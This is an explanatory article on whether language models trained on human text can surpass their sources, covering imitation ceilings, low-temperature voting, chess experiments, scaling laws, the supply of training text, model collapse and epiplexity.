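Most human writing comes with no score, unlike a finished board game, which has a winner. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, learned only by predicting the next fragment of web pages, books and encyclopedia articles. Its training rewarded it for predicting what somebody had written, whether or not it was true. A natural worry is that such a model can at best match the people it imitates.

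### The ceiling argument

The imitation penalty is lowest when a model's probabilities match how often people make each choice. If 40% of the players who reach a certain chess position find the best move, a perfect predictor gives that move a probability of 0.4. If the model then picks its moves at random according to these probabilities, it finds the best move 40% of the time and makes every human mistake as often as people do.

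Zhang and colleagues turned this argument into a proof. They assume that k experts respond to the same situations, that each contributes an equal share of the data, and that the model learns from unlimited data without error. The model then learns the average of the experts:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) × Σ f_i(y|x)

Here x is a situation, y is a response, and f_i(y|x) is the probability that expert i gives that response. The average reward of such a mixture equals the average of the experts' rewards, so it can't exceed the reward of the best expert. If three players find the best move 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, the model finds it 40% of the time. A larger network would not help, because the proof assumes perfect learning.

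Even under these assumptions, the model can beat the typical contributor. If two players find the best move 20% of the time and a third finds it 80% of the time, the model again picks it 40% of the time, which is better than two of the three players.

*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes the same "ceiling" for a program that copies a single expert. The program picks up the expert's mistakes along with the skill, and without a reward it has no signal to correct them. The paper's own program outperforms the expert by adding reinforcement learning.

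The proof assumes that the experts respond using only the information available to the model, that the model samples from its unmodified probabilities, and that every expert writes equally often about every topic. These assumptions may not hold in practice.

### Why text can be harder to predict than to write

Writers often know things that a reader has not yet seen. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives the example of a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the text from left to right has to factor each product. Scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, while the model has to predict the results from the description of the method. An author may spend an hour on a verse that the model must continue with a fixed, small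 amount of computation per word.

Yudkowsky similarly argues that someone who knows you well enough to predict your errors is not necessarily prone to them. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, from the newsletter AGI Friday, also answers the ceiling argument by distinguishing between predicting a text and writing it.

Some text does not come from human skill. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* describes a hypothetical training set that includes many games between copies of the chess program Stockfish. A person may have posted the games, but a model would have to play chess at Stockfish's level to predict the moves very well.

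The factoring example shows only that predicting text can be hard, not how capable a model will become. Nobody knows a practical method for factoring very large numbers on an ordinary computer, and Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models obviously won't manage it. A model can fail to predict text that requires such factoring and still predict everything else very well.

Reproducing the distribution of human text can require more than human ability, as the results sections and the Stockfish games show. A perfect predictor that read about a new experiment would write the kind of results that the experiment produces, which no scientist can reliably do without running it. Zhang and colleagues' proof still applies, but the "expert" that the model can't beat is now a scientist with a laboratory, or Stockfish. A model that learned chess from Stockfish's games would play better than any human, but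 no better than Stockfish.

This removes the human level as a limit in principle, but it does not show that any model will get that far. One critic in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* saw no reason to think that existing designs could ever predict so well with a realistic size and amount of data. Models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics, which supports that doubt. Yudkowsky answered that he was only rebutting the claim that a model trained to imitate people has no reason to learn abilities they lack. He is right on that narrow point, because the penalty keeps falling as predictions improve beyond what a person could manage.

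His claim that the training task is "harder than being an actual human" is less convincing. Another commenter pointed out that human brains also predict their sensory input, and that this task has no upper limit either. Near-perfect prediction of anything complicated, including text, is harder than ordinary human life.

Accurate prediction also does not guarantee good output. An actor who could foresee all your mistakes would repeat them when playing you. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* suggested that a model might write a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, if prompted with an announcement that a thoroughly checked proof followed. But nearly every such announcement so far has been followed by a flawed proof, so an accurate predictor might well write a flawed one too.

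Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has raised a related objection about long outputs. According to a commenter's summary, he argues that a model predicts well only while the preceding text resembles what people write. Once it continues from its own words, a small error can lead to larger ones. In 2023, for example, ChatGPT sometimes wrote during a chess game that a queen had been captured when it hadn't, then chose its next moves as if it had. Other commenters replied that people also make mistakes while writing and go back to fix them. Errors therefore need not accumulate if the model learns to notice them.

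### How temperature turns many writers into a vote

Temperature, written T, is a setting that adjusts a model's probabilities before sampling to control how strongly it favors its most probable output. The usual rule raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose that players find the right move in a position 40% of the time and make each of six wrong moves 10% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so the right move gets a weight of 0.4², or 0.16, and each wrong move gets 0.01. The right move's share is 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or about 73%. The last column of the table shows a different position, where 40% of players again find the right move but the other 60% all make the same mistake.

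| Temperature | Right, if mistakes are scattered | Right, if 60% share one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30% | 43% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

At a temperature near zero, the model always gives the most common answer. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the people in the data, although the right answer only needs more votes than any other answer. They prove that low temperatures let a model beat its best expert exactly when the most common answers, taken together, do better than that expert.

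Averaging players' choices can identify the right move even if every player usually gets it wrong. Suppose two players each find the right move 40% of the time, but one otherwise pushes a pawn too early and the other otherwise retreats a bishop. Each player's most frequent move is a mistake, but the average gives 40% to the right move and 30% to each mistake, so a model trained on both players will choose correctly at a low temperature.

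Voting can also correct a single expert's random errors. If a player knows the best move but occasionally slips, the best move is still the most common one in the records. Lowering the temperature can therefore correct some mistakes without any reward, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis's ceiling strictly applies only to mistakes the expert makes habitually.

### Chess models that beat their teachers

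Zhang and colleagues tested this with small language models called ChessFormers. They used games from Lichess, a free chess website, by players rated below a cap of 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. They trained each model to predict the next character in games written as plain text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without giving it a board, a list of rules or the players' ratings. They then measured each model's strength over 300 games against three levels of Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed five times in a row to write a legal move.

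The models with rating caps of 1,000 and 1,300 both reached about 1,500 at a temperature of 0.001. As the theory predicts, they surpassed every player in their data only at low temperatures. The model with a cap of 1,500 did not surpass its cap at any temperature.

To see where the improvement came from, the researchers used Stockfish to evaluate positions from 100 games played by the model with a cap of 1,000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to about 40% on average. The change made little difference in most positions, but in a few it added more than 5 percentage points. A weak player may play sensibly for a long time and then lose a queen. Other players seldom make the same blunder in the same position, so the vote filters it out.

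Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its data contained less variety. In their account, a player rated 1,000 resembles a player rated 1,500 who makes extra random mistakes, but a player rated 1,500 does not resemble a noisy version of one rated 2,000. They measured variety with the entropy of the moves people chose in common positions:

H = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

Here p is the share of players who chose a move, and n is the number of legal moves. H is 1 if all moves are equally popular and 0 if all players choose the same one. With seven legal moves, the scattered mistakes in the example above give an H of about 0.90, and the shared mistake gives 0.35. On average, H fell as the rating cap rose, which fits the explanation.

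The evidence for it is still thin. The researchers had only three data sets and could measure H mainly in openings and endgames, because most middle-game positions occur only once. H is also high when a position has several equally good moves, and then there are no mistakes to filter out. Another explanation is that a network this small, playing without a board, can't get much beyond 1,500 whatever data it learns from, since the two successful models also stopped at about that rating.

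Zhang and colleagues found similar effects outside chess. Language models answering questions about Wikipedia passages scored higher at lower temperatures. This shows that low temperature reduces errors, but not that the models surpassed their sources, since nobody measured how well the writers of the training text would have done. The researchers could compare a model with its sources in an artificial sorting task, where five simulated experts labeled examples, each using a slightly different distorted version of the correct rule. A model trained on their labels beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low.

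The chess models outplayed the best players in their training data but were still far weaker than the best humans, since a rating of 1,500 is ordinary on Lichess. Even at the lowest temperature, the model trained on players rated up to 1,000 chose the move Stockfish rated best less than a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues also state that filtering out errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

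Low temperature makes unusual ideas rarer. At a temperature of 0.5, a move as improbable as AlphaGo's move 37 is 25 million times less likely than a move with a probability of 0.5, compared with 5,000 times at a temperature of 1. A high temperature would produce more such moves but also far more bad ones, and a model that only imitates has no search to tell the good moves from the bad.

### Selection and generalization

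This kind of vote is skill denoising, the first of three mechanisms that Abreu and colleagues distinguish. The other two are selection and generalization. To test all three, the researchers created a fictional world of about 25,000 people, places and other things, linked by 54,500 facts such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss." Because the names are fictional, a language model can't have read the answers before. Simulated experts, each with a limited share of true beliefs, wrote millions of paragraphs about this world, and the researchers trained language models on those paragraphs. A model passed a question if it could complete a true fact.

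In the denoising experiment, each expert knew only a fifth of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0, but only about 20%, like the experts themselves, at temperature 1. For a typical fact, the right answer was the most common one because about 20 experts gave it and the other 80 gave many different wrong answers, though real misconceptions are seldom so varied.

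Selection, in which the model follows the right source for each question, can help when people share a mistake. In the ceiling proof, every expert contributes equally to every topic, but in practice lawyers write more about law than doctors do. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical ones correctly, and a doctor does the reverse. Each scores 60% on a test with equal numbers of both. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, a model that samples at temperature 1 scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%, or 78%, in both fields, which beats both people without any vote. If they had written equally about both fields, the model would have scored 60%, consistent with the proof.

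Abreu and colleagues prove that for two experts, a and b, the model can beat both in this way only if the average of

(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)

over all test questions is greater than zero. Here r is an expert's reward on a question, and g is the expert's share of the text about it. In other words, whoever knows more about a topic must tend to write more about it. Selection and voting can also work together. In the position where 60% of players share a mistake, suppose those players record their games only half as often as the others. Their mistake then makes up 43% of the records, the right move makes up 57%, and a low temperature gives the right move every time.

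In the selection experiment, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain topics. With enough experts, the model was nearly perfectly accurate, and its accuracy rose as the experts stuck more closely to facts they knew. But the experts' errors were still random replacements, so the experiment did not test a misconception that most of them shared. On the real internet, people with strong false beliefs may also write more than those who know better, in which case selection would make the model worse.

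Selection explains why a chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky's novels, a range that few if any people could match. Such a model can outscore every contributor to its data on a test that covers all three fields. It may still know less about cryptography than the best cryptographer, and every fact it gives may have come from someone who already knew it.

Generalization can also let a model combine facts from different experts. One expert in the invented world knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows that Morrathis Voidstrider heads the government there. Neither can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died, but a model that learned from both might. To test this, the researchers trained a larger model on single facts and on about 80,000 combined facts, each joining two facts that the same expert knew. They then asked it about combinations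 that no expert knew.

The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with about 20% for guessing the most common answer of the right type. Rewording the training paragraphs in several ways raised the result to 37%. When the model could write down the intermediate step (here, Galadron Abyss) before answering, it got over 60%. Abreu and colleagues note that writing out the step turns generalization into selection, because an expert knew the answer to each half of the question.

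These scores are low given that the model had learned almost all of the single facts. Abreu and colleagues had reasoned that a learner that favors simple solutions should learn to combine facts once the training set contains more combined facts than there are single facts, because storing the single facts and one rule for joining them would then be simpler than memorizing every combination. With 80,000 combinations and 54,500 single facts, their condition seems to hold unless the joining rule is very complicated, but the model still failed on most of the new questions. Either the network only weakly favors simple solutions or its training has trouble finding them.

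Even so, generalization is the only one of the three mechanisms that produces answers no contributor knew, and such answers can be useful. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, tend to have unusually viscous blood. He found no paper that made the connection, and proposed fish oil as a treatment. A model trained on both sets of papers could in principle do the same. It would then have gone beyond what people knew, though only a short step beyond facts they had already published.

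Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover "skill discovery". If neither set of papers had existed, nobody could have learned how fish oil affects blood by combining other texts, and somebody would have had to measure it. A new method of proof may require a concept that nobody has written down, which is the case Genewein and colleagues address with their "abstraction barrier".

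### Convergence on a fixed body of text

Whatever these mechanisms can extract from human text, there may be a limit to how much more a better model would get out of it. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models trained to predict the same kind of text will become more and more alike, even if some developers spend vastly more on training than others. They start from an estimate of how the average penalty L falls as training compute C grows:

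L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute brings the penalty below 1.7, because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable. A penalty of 1.7 corresponds to giving the actual next fragment of text a probability of about 18%. The other term is the part that a better model can still remove, and it halves with roughly every hundredfold increase in compute:

| Training compute (operations) | Penalty above the minimum |
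|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.85 |
| 10²² | 0.42 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.20 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.10 |

A hundred times more compute lowers the penalty by 0.43 at the top of the table but by only 0.10 at the bottom. Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on a model with one who starts at $1,000 and multiplies that sum by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. Under their formula, the gap between the two models grows for a little over three years, to about 0.20, and then shrinks to less than 0.09 after ten years. To tell with 95% confidence which model predicts better, an ideal observer would need about 13 fragments of text on average at a gap of 0.20, and about 265 at a gap of 0.01.

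Evidence from real models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that models in a fixed price range had been catching up with the best ones. For models of a fixed size, the gap seemed to stay the same or grow, though they called this evidence inconclusive. Multiple-choice tests also tend to make models look more alike over time, since no model can score above 100%.

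The calculation compares models with each other, not with people. The models converge on a perfect predictor of human text, which, by Yudkowsky's argument, could be far better than people at some things. Convergence would mean that extra compute improves prediction less and less, which could happen above the human level as well as below it.

A small difference in the average penalty can also hide a large difference in ability, as Gundlach and colleagues recognize. Suppose one fragment in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. A model that can't add gives the correct answer a probability of 10%, and a model that can add gives it nearly 100%. The second model's penalty is about 2.3 lower on each such fragment, but its average penalty is only 0.00023 lower. If rare passages depend on the most difficult skills, models may continue to gain important abilities long after the average penalty has almost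 stopped falling. Competitive games are another exception, because an opponent can look for the situations that a slightly weaker model handles badly.

The most important limit on Gundlach and colleagues' argument is that it assumes a model learns from a fixed distribution of human text. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which a model or simulator produces, change what a model learns from, and the researchers say they are uncertain whether their argument holds in those cases. By 2025 leading developers were using both, so only the first stage of their models' training fit the assumption.

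## The supply of human text and training on machine-made text, 2022 to 2026

The curve that Gundlach and colleagues used relates the penalty to compute alone, so it can't show what happens when compute keeps growing but the amount of text does not. Showing that requires a formula with separate terms for model size and the amount of text.

### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published such a formula in 2022. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a language model that the team trained to test it:

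L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the average penalty per token. A token is a fragment of text, about 0.8 of an English word on average. N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable weights, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the floor, like the 1.7 in Gundlach and colleagues' formula. The second term is the penalty added by having too small a model, and the third is the penalty added by having too little text.

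Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that reconstructed part of their data, arrived at somewhat different numbers:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Further fits in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) put the floor at about 1.9 and the exponent for data between 0.44 and 0.46. The constants are therefore less certain than their decimals suggest, but all these fits have the same shape. With the 2024 constants and a fixed supply of one trillion tokens, the formula gives:

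| Parameters | Floor | Cost of a small model | Cost of little text | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.817 | 0.357 | 0.085 | 2.26 |
| 10 billion | 1.817 | 0.160 | 0.085 | 2.06 |
| 100 billion | 1.817 | 0.072 | 0.085 | 1.97 |
| 1 trillion | 1.817 | 0.032 | 0.085 | 1.93 |
| Unlimited | 1.817 | 0 | 0.085 | 1.90 |

No model trained on this text gets below 1.90, however large it is. Fifteen times as much text would lower the limit to 1.85.

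Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D operations. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers get the most from their compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. To make the best use of a hundred times more compute, developers therefore need a model ten times larger and ten times more text. Once the text runs out, they can only enlarge the model, which improves performance less and less.

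### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the supply of public human text in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and revised their estimate in 2024. The revision starts from about 250 billion web pages in Google's index, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, their median estimate was 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

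Much of this text is spam or repetition, so Epoch AI's researchers assumed that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it. They also assumed that training on the same text several times is equivalent to having three to five times as much text. *Will we run out of data?*, Epoch AI's summary of the paper, puts the resulting stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

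The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, they would reach about 330 trillion tokens by 2028. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a projection of future compute and estimated a median year of 2028 for using the whole stock. Epoch AI gives an 80% range from 2026 to 2032. The date comes sooner if developers train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, as many do because small models are cheaper to run. With five times the usual ratio, the stock would last until 2027.

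The 2022 version predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024, according to Epoch AI, though Fortune (2024) gives the original date as 2026. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high-quality, roughly half from the web and half from books, scientific papers and similar sources. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages can work better than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Other experiments showed that a model can read the same text several times with little harm, which raised it another two to five times.

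Such large corrections moved the date by only four years because demand grows exponentially. It multiplies by 2.4 each year, so doubling the stock delays exhaustion by less than ten months. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding private messages and closed social networks would bring the total to about 3,000 trillion tokens but delay exhaustion by only a year and a half. Training on this text would also violate its writers' privacy. Paying people to write more would not help much either. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

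The date marks the first training run that uses all the available text, and models could still improve afterward. Epoch AI calculates that with 300 trillion tokens, larger models could bring gains equivalent to about a hundred times more compute before reaching a plateau. Under the Chinchilla formula, that plateau is only 0.01 above the loss floor with the 2024 constants and 0.04 above it with the original ones. But this estimate extends the formula far beyond the models used to fit it, and a small average penalty can hide important failures in rare passages.

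### Spending more compute on the same text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model can get when the amount of text is fixed but compute is unlimited. They trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text. Repeating the text lowered the penalty on new text at first, but after too many passes the penalty rose because the models were overfitting, which means learning accidental details of the training text that do not carry over to other text. Larger models did not solve the problem. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

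Kim and colleagues found two remedies. One was weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero during training and so discourages a network from storing details that rarely help. The best strength for their largest models was about 30 times the usual value. With this change, the penalty fell steadily as models grew, toward an estimated limit of 3.43. The other remedy was an ensemble, a group of models that differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they read the text. Averaging the models' predictions lowered the limit to 3.27, even though each model had only 300 million parameters. By combining larger models with larger ensembles, they reached a result that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match.

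An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but a single small model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the benefit. A fresh network trained to imitate another of the same size also predicted new text better than the original.

The Chinchilla formula adds separate terms for model size and amount of text, so it predicts that extra text helps small and large models equally. But Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that when models reread a small text, the shortage hurts the larger models' performance more. They also trained models on copies of the text with random tokens hidden, which made it harder for the models to rely on memorized details. Adding this to strong weight decay helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

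Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, used a formula from earlier that year that adds a cost for overfitting:

L = E + A / N^α + B / (U × R)^β + P × (R − 1)^δ × (N / U^γ)^κ

U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of passes through them. The last term is zero for a single pass, grows with more passes and larger models, and shrinks with more text. Under this formula, a developer with 100 million tokens who followed the previous recipe would reach a minimum penalty of 3.35 and then get worse results by using more compute. Baron and colleagues adjusted weight decay and the learning rate to the size of each run and added ensembles. With these changes, the penalty kept falling as compute grew and dropped below 3.20.

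These savings are large, but the training sets were tiny. Llama 3, a 2024 model, trained on 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many as Kim and colleagues used. Their extrapolations suggest that the improvement persists with more text, but nobody has shown this at full scale. If it does persist, a fivefold saving would cover less than two years of growth in demand.

### Model collapse

Machines can write as much text as developers want. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone were producing 100 billion words a day in 2024. But training on such text can make a model's output worse. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model on human text, then trained each later model on the output of the one before it. The quality of the text declined with each generation. In their best-known example, the ninth-generation model responded to a prompt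 about medieval buildings by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

They called this model collapse. According to the summary in *Anchored or Drifting* (2026), the tails of the original distribution disappear, meaning the rare cases far from the average. To see why, suppose a measurement follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The first model fits a curve to 100 real measurements, using their average and their mean squared distance from it. It then generates 100 samples, the next model fits a curve to those, and so on.

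Each fit reduces the expected variance by 1%, because the model measures distances from the samples' own average, which is always at least as close to them as the true average. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original, and after 500 it is below 1%. At the start, one sample in 370 lies more than 3 units from the center, but only about one in 1.4 million does when the variance is 0.37.

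Statisticians often correct for this bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100, which keeps the expected variance at 1. But in a typical chain of models, the variance still falls to about 36% of its original value after 100 generations, and the average stays at 1 only because a few chains have very wide curves. The center of the curve also moves. Without the correction, it typically ends up about 0.8 units from where it began, so different chains would settle on different narrow ranges.

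Models can lose facts in a similar way. If one text in 10,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model generates 10,000 texts with the same frequency, there is a 37% chance that none of them mention it. If none do, the next model cannot learn about the disease from them. A low temperature, which helped the chess models beat their teachers, speeds up this loss because it makes rare outputs rarer. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), recovery is nearly impossible once a model has collapsed.

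### Keeping the original data

The chain in this example discards the real measurements after the first fit, and developers have no reason to do that. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) instead trained each new model on the original data and everything that earlier models had generated. They proved that in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship, the error then stays below a fixed limit no matter how many generations follow.

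The same reasoning works for the bell curve. Suppose each generation adds 100 samples to a growing pool. When it is added, the second batch makes up half of the pool, the third makes up a third, and the hundredth makes up a hundredth, so later errors have steadily less influence. The squared errors add up in proportion to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds about 1.64, so the expected variance never falls below about 98% of its original value.

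Another arrangement keeps the training set the same size but replaces part of it with fresh real data each round. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) analyzes this kind of loop for image generators. In the bell curve example, if 10 of the 100 samples are new measurements, the expected variance settles at about 95% of its original value. Even one new measurement in 100 keeps it at about 66%.

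Researchers still disagree about how much real data is necessary. The 2026 review cites a proof that the share of real data must stay high enough for training to remain stable. But when data accumulates, that share falls toward zero, reaching 1% after 100 batches, and the bell curve still does not collapse. These results are compatible because accumulated data includes many early samples that are close to the originals, whereas a training set of fixed size may contain only the latest model's output. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites work from November 2026, *Model collapse is avoidable even as real data vanishes*, which treats the bell-curve case.

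Other researchers have changed how models are trained. *ForTIFAI* (2025) describes a training penalty that excludes tokens the model already predicts with high confidence, since these are more likely to be typical machine output. In its tests, each model trained on one new portion of human text and older portions that earlier models had rewritten. The penalty reduced the decline in several language models.

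Careless training can therefore cause model collapse, but this does not show that machine-made text is useless. Collapse also concerns models trained on the output of models like themselves. Transformer reports that the major companies routinely train small models on the output of their largest ones, which are more capable than the models they train.

### Filtering with a verifier

Keeping the original data prevents a decline, but at best it returns a model to the quality of its source. Using a verifier to select which generated examples to keep can do better. Feng and colleagues (2024) studied two tasks in which training on generated data made models worse, computing the eigenvalues of a matrix (numbers that describe how it stretches space) and summarizing news articles. In both, selection by a verifier stopped the decline, even if the verifier made mistakes.

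Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of problems, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 360 right ones and 60 wrong ones, so about 86% of the answers used to train the next model are right, compared with 40% before filtering. A verifier that accepted half of the answers at random would leave the figure at 40%.

Filtering cannot supply an answer that the model never produces. It may also reduce variety, since the easiest problems yield the most accepted answers. It requires a verifier, which is why Villalobos and colleagues considered synthetic data most promising in mathematics, programming and games, and less certain for ordinary language. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) proposes training a neural network as the filter, but this still requires a source for the standard the network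 applies.

### What processing data cannot add

A theorem from information theory seems to rule out any benefit from synthetic data. The data processing inequality concerns some fact about the world, W, a set of data X that depends on it, and a second set Y that somebody makes from X alone:

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Suppose W is the result of a coin toss and X is a report from a witness who is right 90% of the time. The report carries about 0.53 bits about the toss. A thousand paraphrases of the report together carry no more than that. Reports from ten independent, equally reliable witnesses would carry nearly the full bit, because each witness saw the coin.

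The theorem therefore implies that a model cannot learn new facts about the world by rewriting old text. If nothing that people have written bears on how a new drug affects the liver, somebody has to run a trial. In practice, papers on similar drugs may contain some evidence, but nobody knows how much can be inferred from them.

The limit applies to the information in the whole data set, which can be far more than any one contributor knows. When a model combines the votes of many chess players or connects the medical papers on fish oil with those on Raynaud's syndrome, it uses information already in the data set. The inequality therefore does not prevent a model from surpassing the best contributor.

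It also does not apply when Y depends on something other than X. For example, if a laboratory tests a model's suggestions and developers train on the results, the tests add information. Genewein and colleagues expect that training on interaction with simulations and the real world could make the shortage of text fairly easy to overcome.

Mathematics avoids the inequality's limit in another way. Mathematicians had known since 1876 that 2⁶⁷ − 1, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, is not prime, but nobody knew its factors until Frank Nelson Cole published them in 1903: 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. These factors follow from the number itself, so in information theory they contain no information for somebody who already knows the number. Cole's readers still learned something, because they could not instantly see every consequence of what they knew, as the theory assumes an observer can. Turing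 had criticized this assumption. Theorems follow from axioms in the same way, so a machine can prove any number of new theorems without new data and without violating the inequality.

### Information for an observer with limited compute

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of information for observers with limited computing power. Its starting example is AlphaZero. A short program can state the rules of chess and the training procedure, so by the usual measures the trained network contains almost no information beyond that program. Yet the network plays better than any person, and its weights take up megabytes.

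Their definition begins with the shortest way to describe data in two parts, a program P and whatever the program fails to predict. Only programs that run within a time limit T may compete:

P* = the program that minimizes |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

|P| is the program's length in bits, and the second part is the expected penalty on the data, also in bits. The length of the winning program is the data's epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. It measures the structure that an observer with this time limit can learn. The expected penalty that remains is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

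Suppose four programs describe the same million bits (the figures are invented):

| Program | Length in bits | Unpredicted bits | Total | Within the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the data as coin tosses | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | Yes |
| Knows the main patterns | 20,000 | 700,000 | 720,000 | Yes |
| Knows many minor patterns | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | Yes |
| Repeats the process that made the data | 500 | 0 | 500 | No |

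The second program is the best choice, so the epiplexity is 20,000 bits. With unlimited time, the fourth would be best, and the epiplexity would fall to 500 bits. An observer with little compute may therefore have more to learn from the data than one with a lot, because it needs many patterns where the observer with more compute can just run the process.

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods adds up how far the penalty at each training step exceeds its final value. The total is low for random data, because the penalty never falls, and for very simple data, because the penalty falls at once. It is high when a network keeps learning for a long time. The more rigorous method usually gives estimates several times smaller, but the two methods mostly rank data sets in the same order.

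One experiment used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbors. The researchers started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The rules are almost equally short and take the same compute to run, but they produced very different data:

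- Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict the result perfectly, so there was little of either kind of information.
- Under rule 30, they made no progress, because the result looked random to them.
- Under rule 54, they improved slowly throughout training as they learned partly predictable patterns.

Computation can therefore create learnable structure from a very short program, though it often creates only noise or repetition. This does not contradict the data processing inequality, because epiplexity is not the quantity that the inequality limits. A developer who wants useful synthetic data still has to find a program that, like rule 54, produces learnable structure.

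An experiment by Finzi and colleagues bears on whether a model that imitates can learn only what its source could do. They wrote a program that produced sequences of eight symbols by looking up, in a random table, how likely each symbol was to follow the last. They showed a model part of the table and then the sequence. The model learned to look up the entries it could see and to estimate the missing ones from the symbols so far. The program never had to estimate anything. This is a small, controlled case of Yudkowsky's point that text can be harder to predict than to write. However, the extra ability is inference about the source, and the model's own sequences would be no better than the program's.

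The order of data can matter as well. The researchers trained models on chess games written with the final position either after the moves or before them. In the usual theory, both versions of a game contain the same information. Working out the moves from the final position is harder, though, and this order gave higher epiplexity. After some further training, both models solved chess puzzles equally well, but the one that had learned the harder order was better at judging which side had the stronger position.

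Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any particular task. A model could learn a lot about cellular automata that is useless in medicine. Their mathematical results are also modest compared with their experiments. They prove only that data exists whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither method of estimating epiplexity gives a signal that takes little compute and could steer a model during training.

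The supply of text is also limited under this measure. If the penalty follows a formula like the Chinchilla law, there is a maximum amount of structure that a learner can extract from a data set, however much compute it uses. This maximum grows in proportion to D^(1−β), where D is the amount of text, so with the 2024 constants, doubling the text raises it by about 55%.

The range of difficulty at which a model can learn from data it generates itself shifts as the model improves. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) uses epiplexity to argue that such data must be neither too simple nor too hard for the current model. The model has nothing more to learn from sums it can already do, and problems far beyond its ability look like noise to it. Self-play automatically kept AlphaGo Zero's games in this range, but a language model that writes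 its own exercises needs another way to keep them there.

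## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities to a language model, 2024 to 2026

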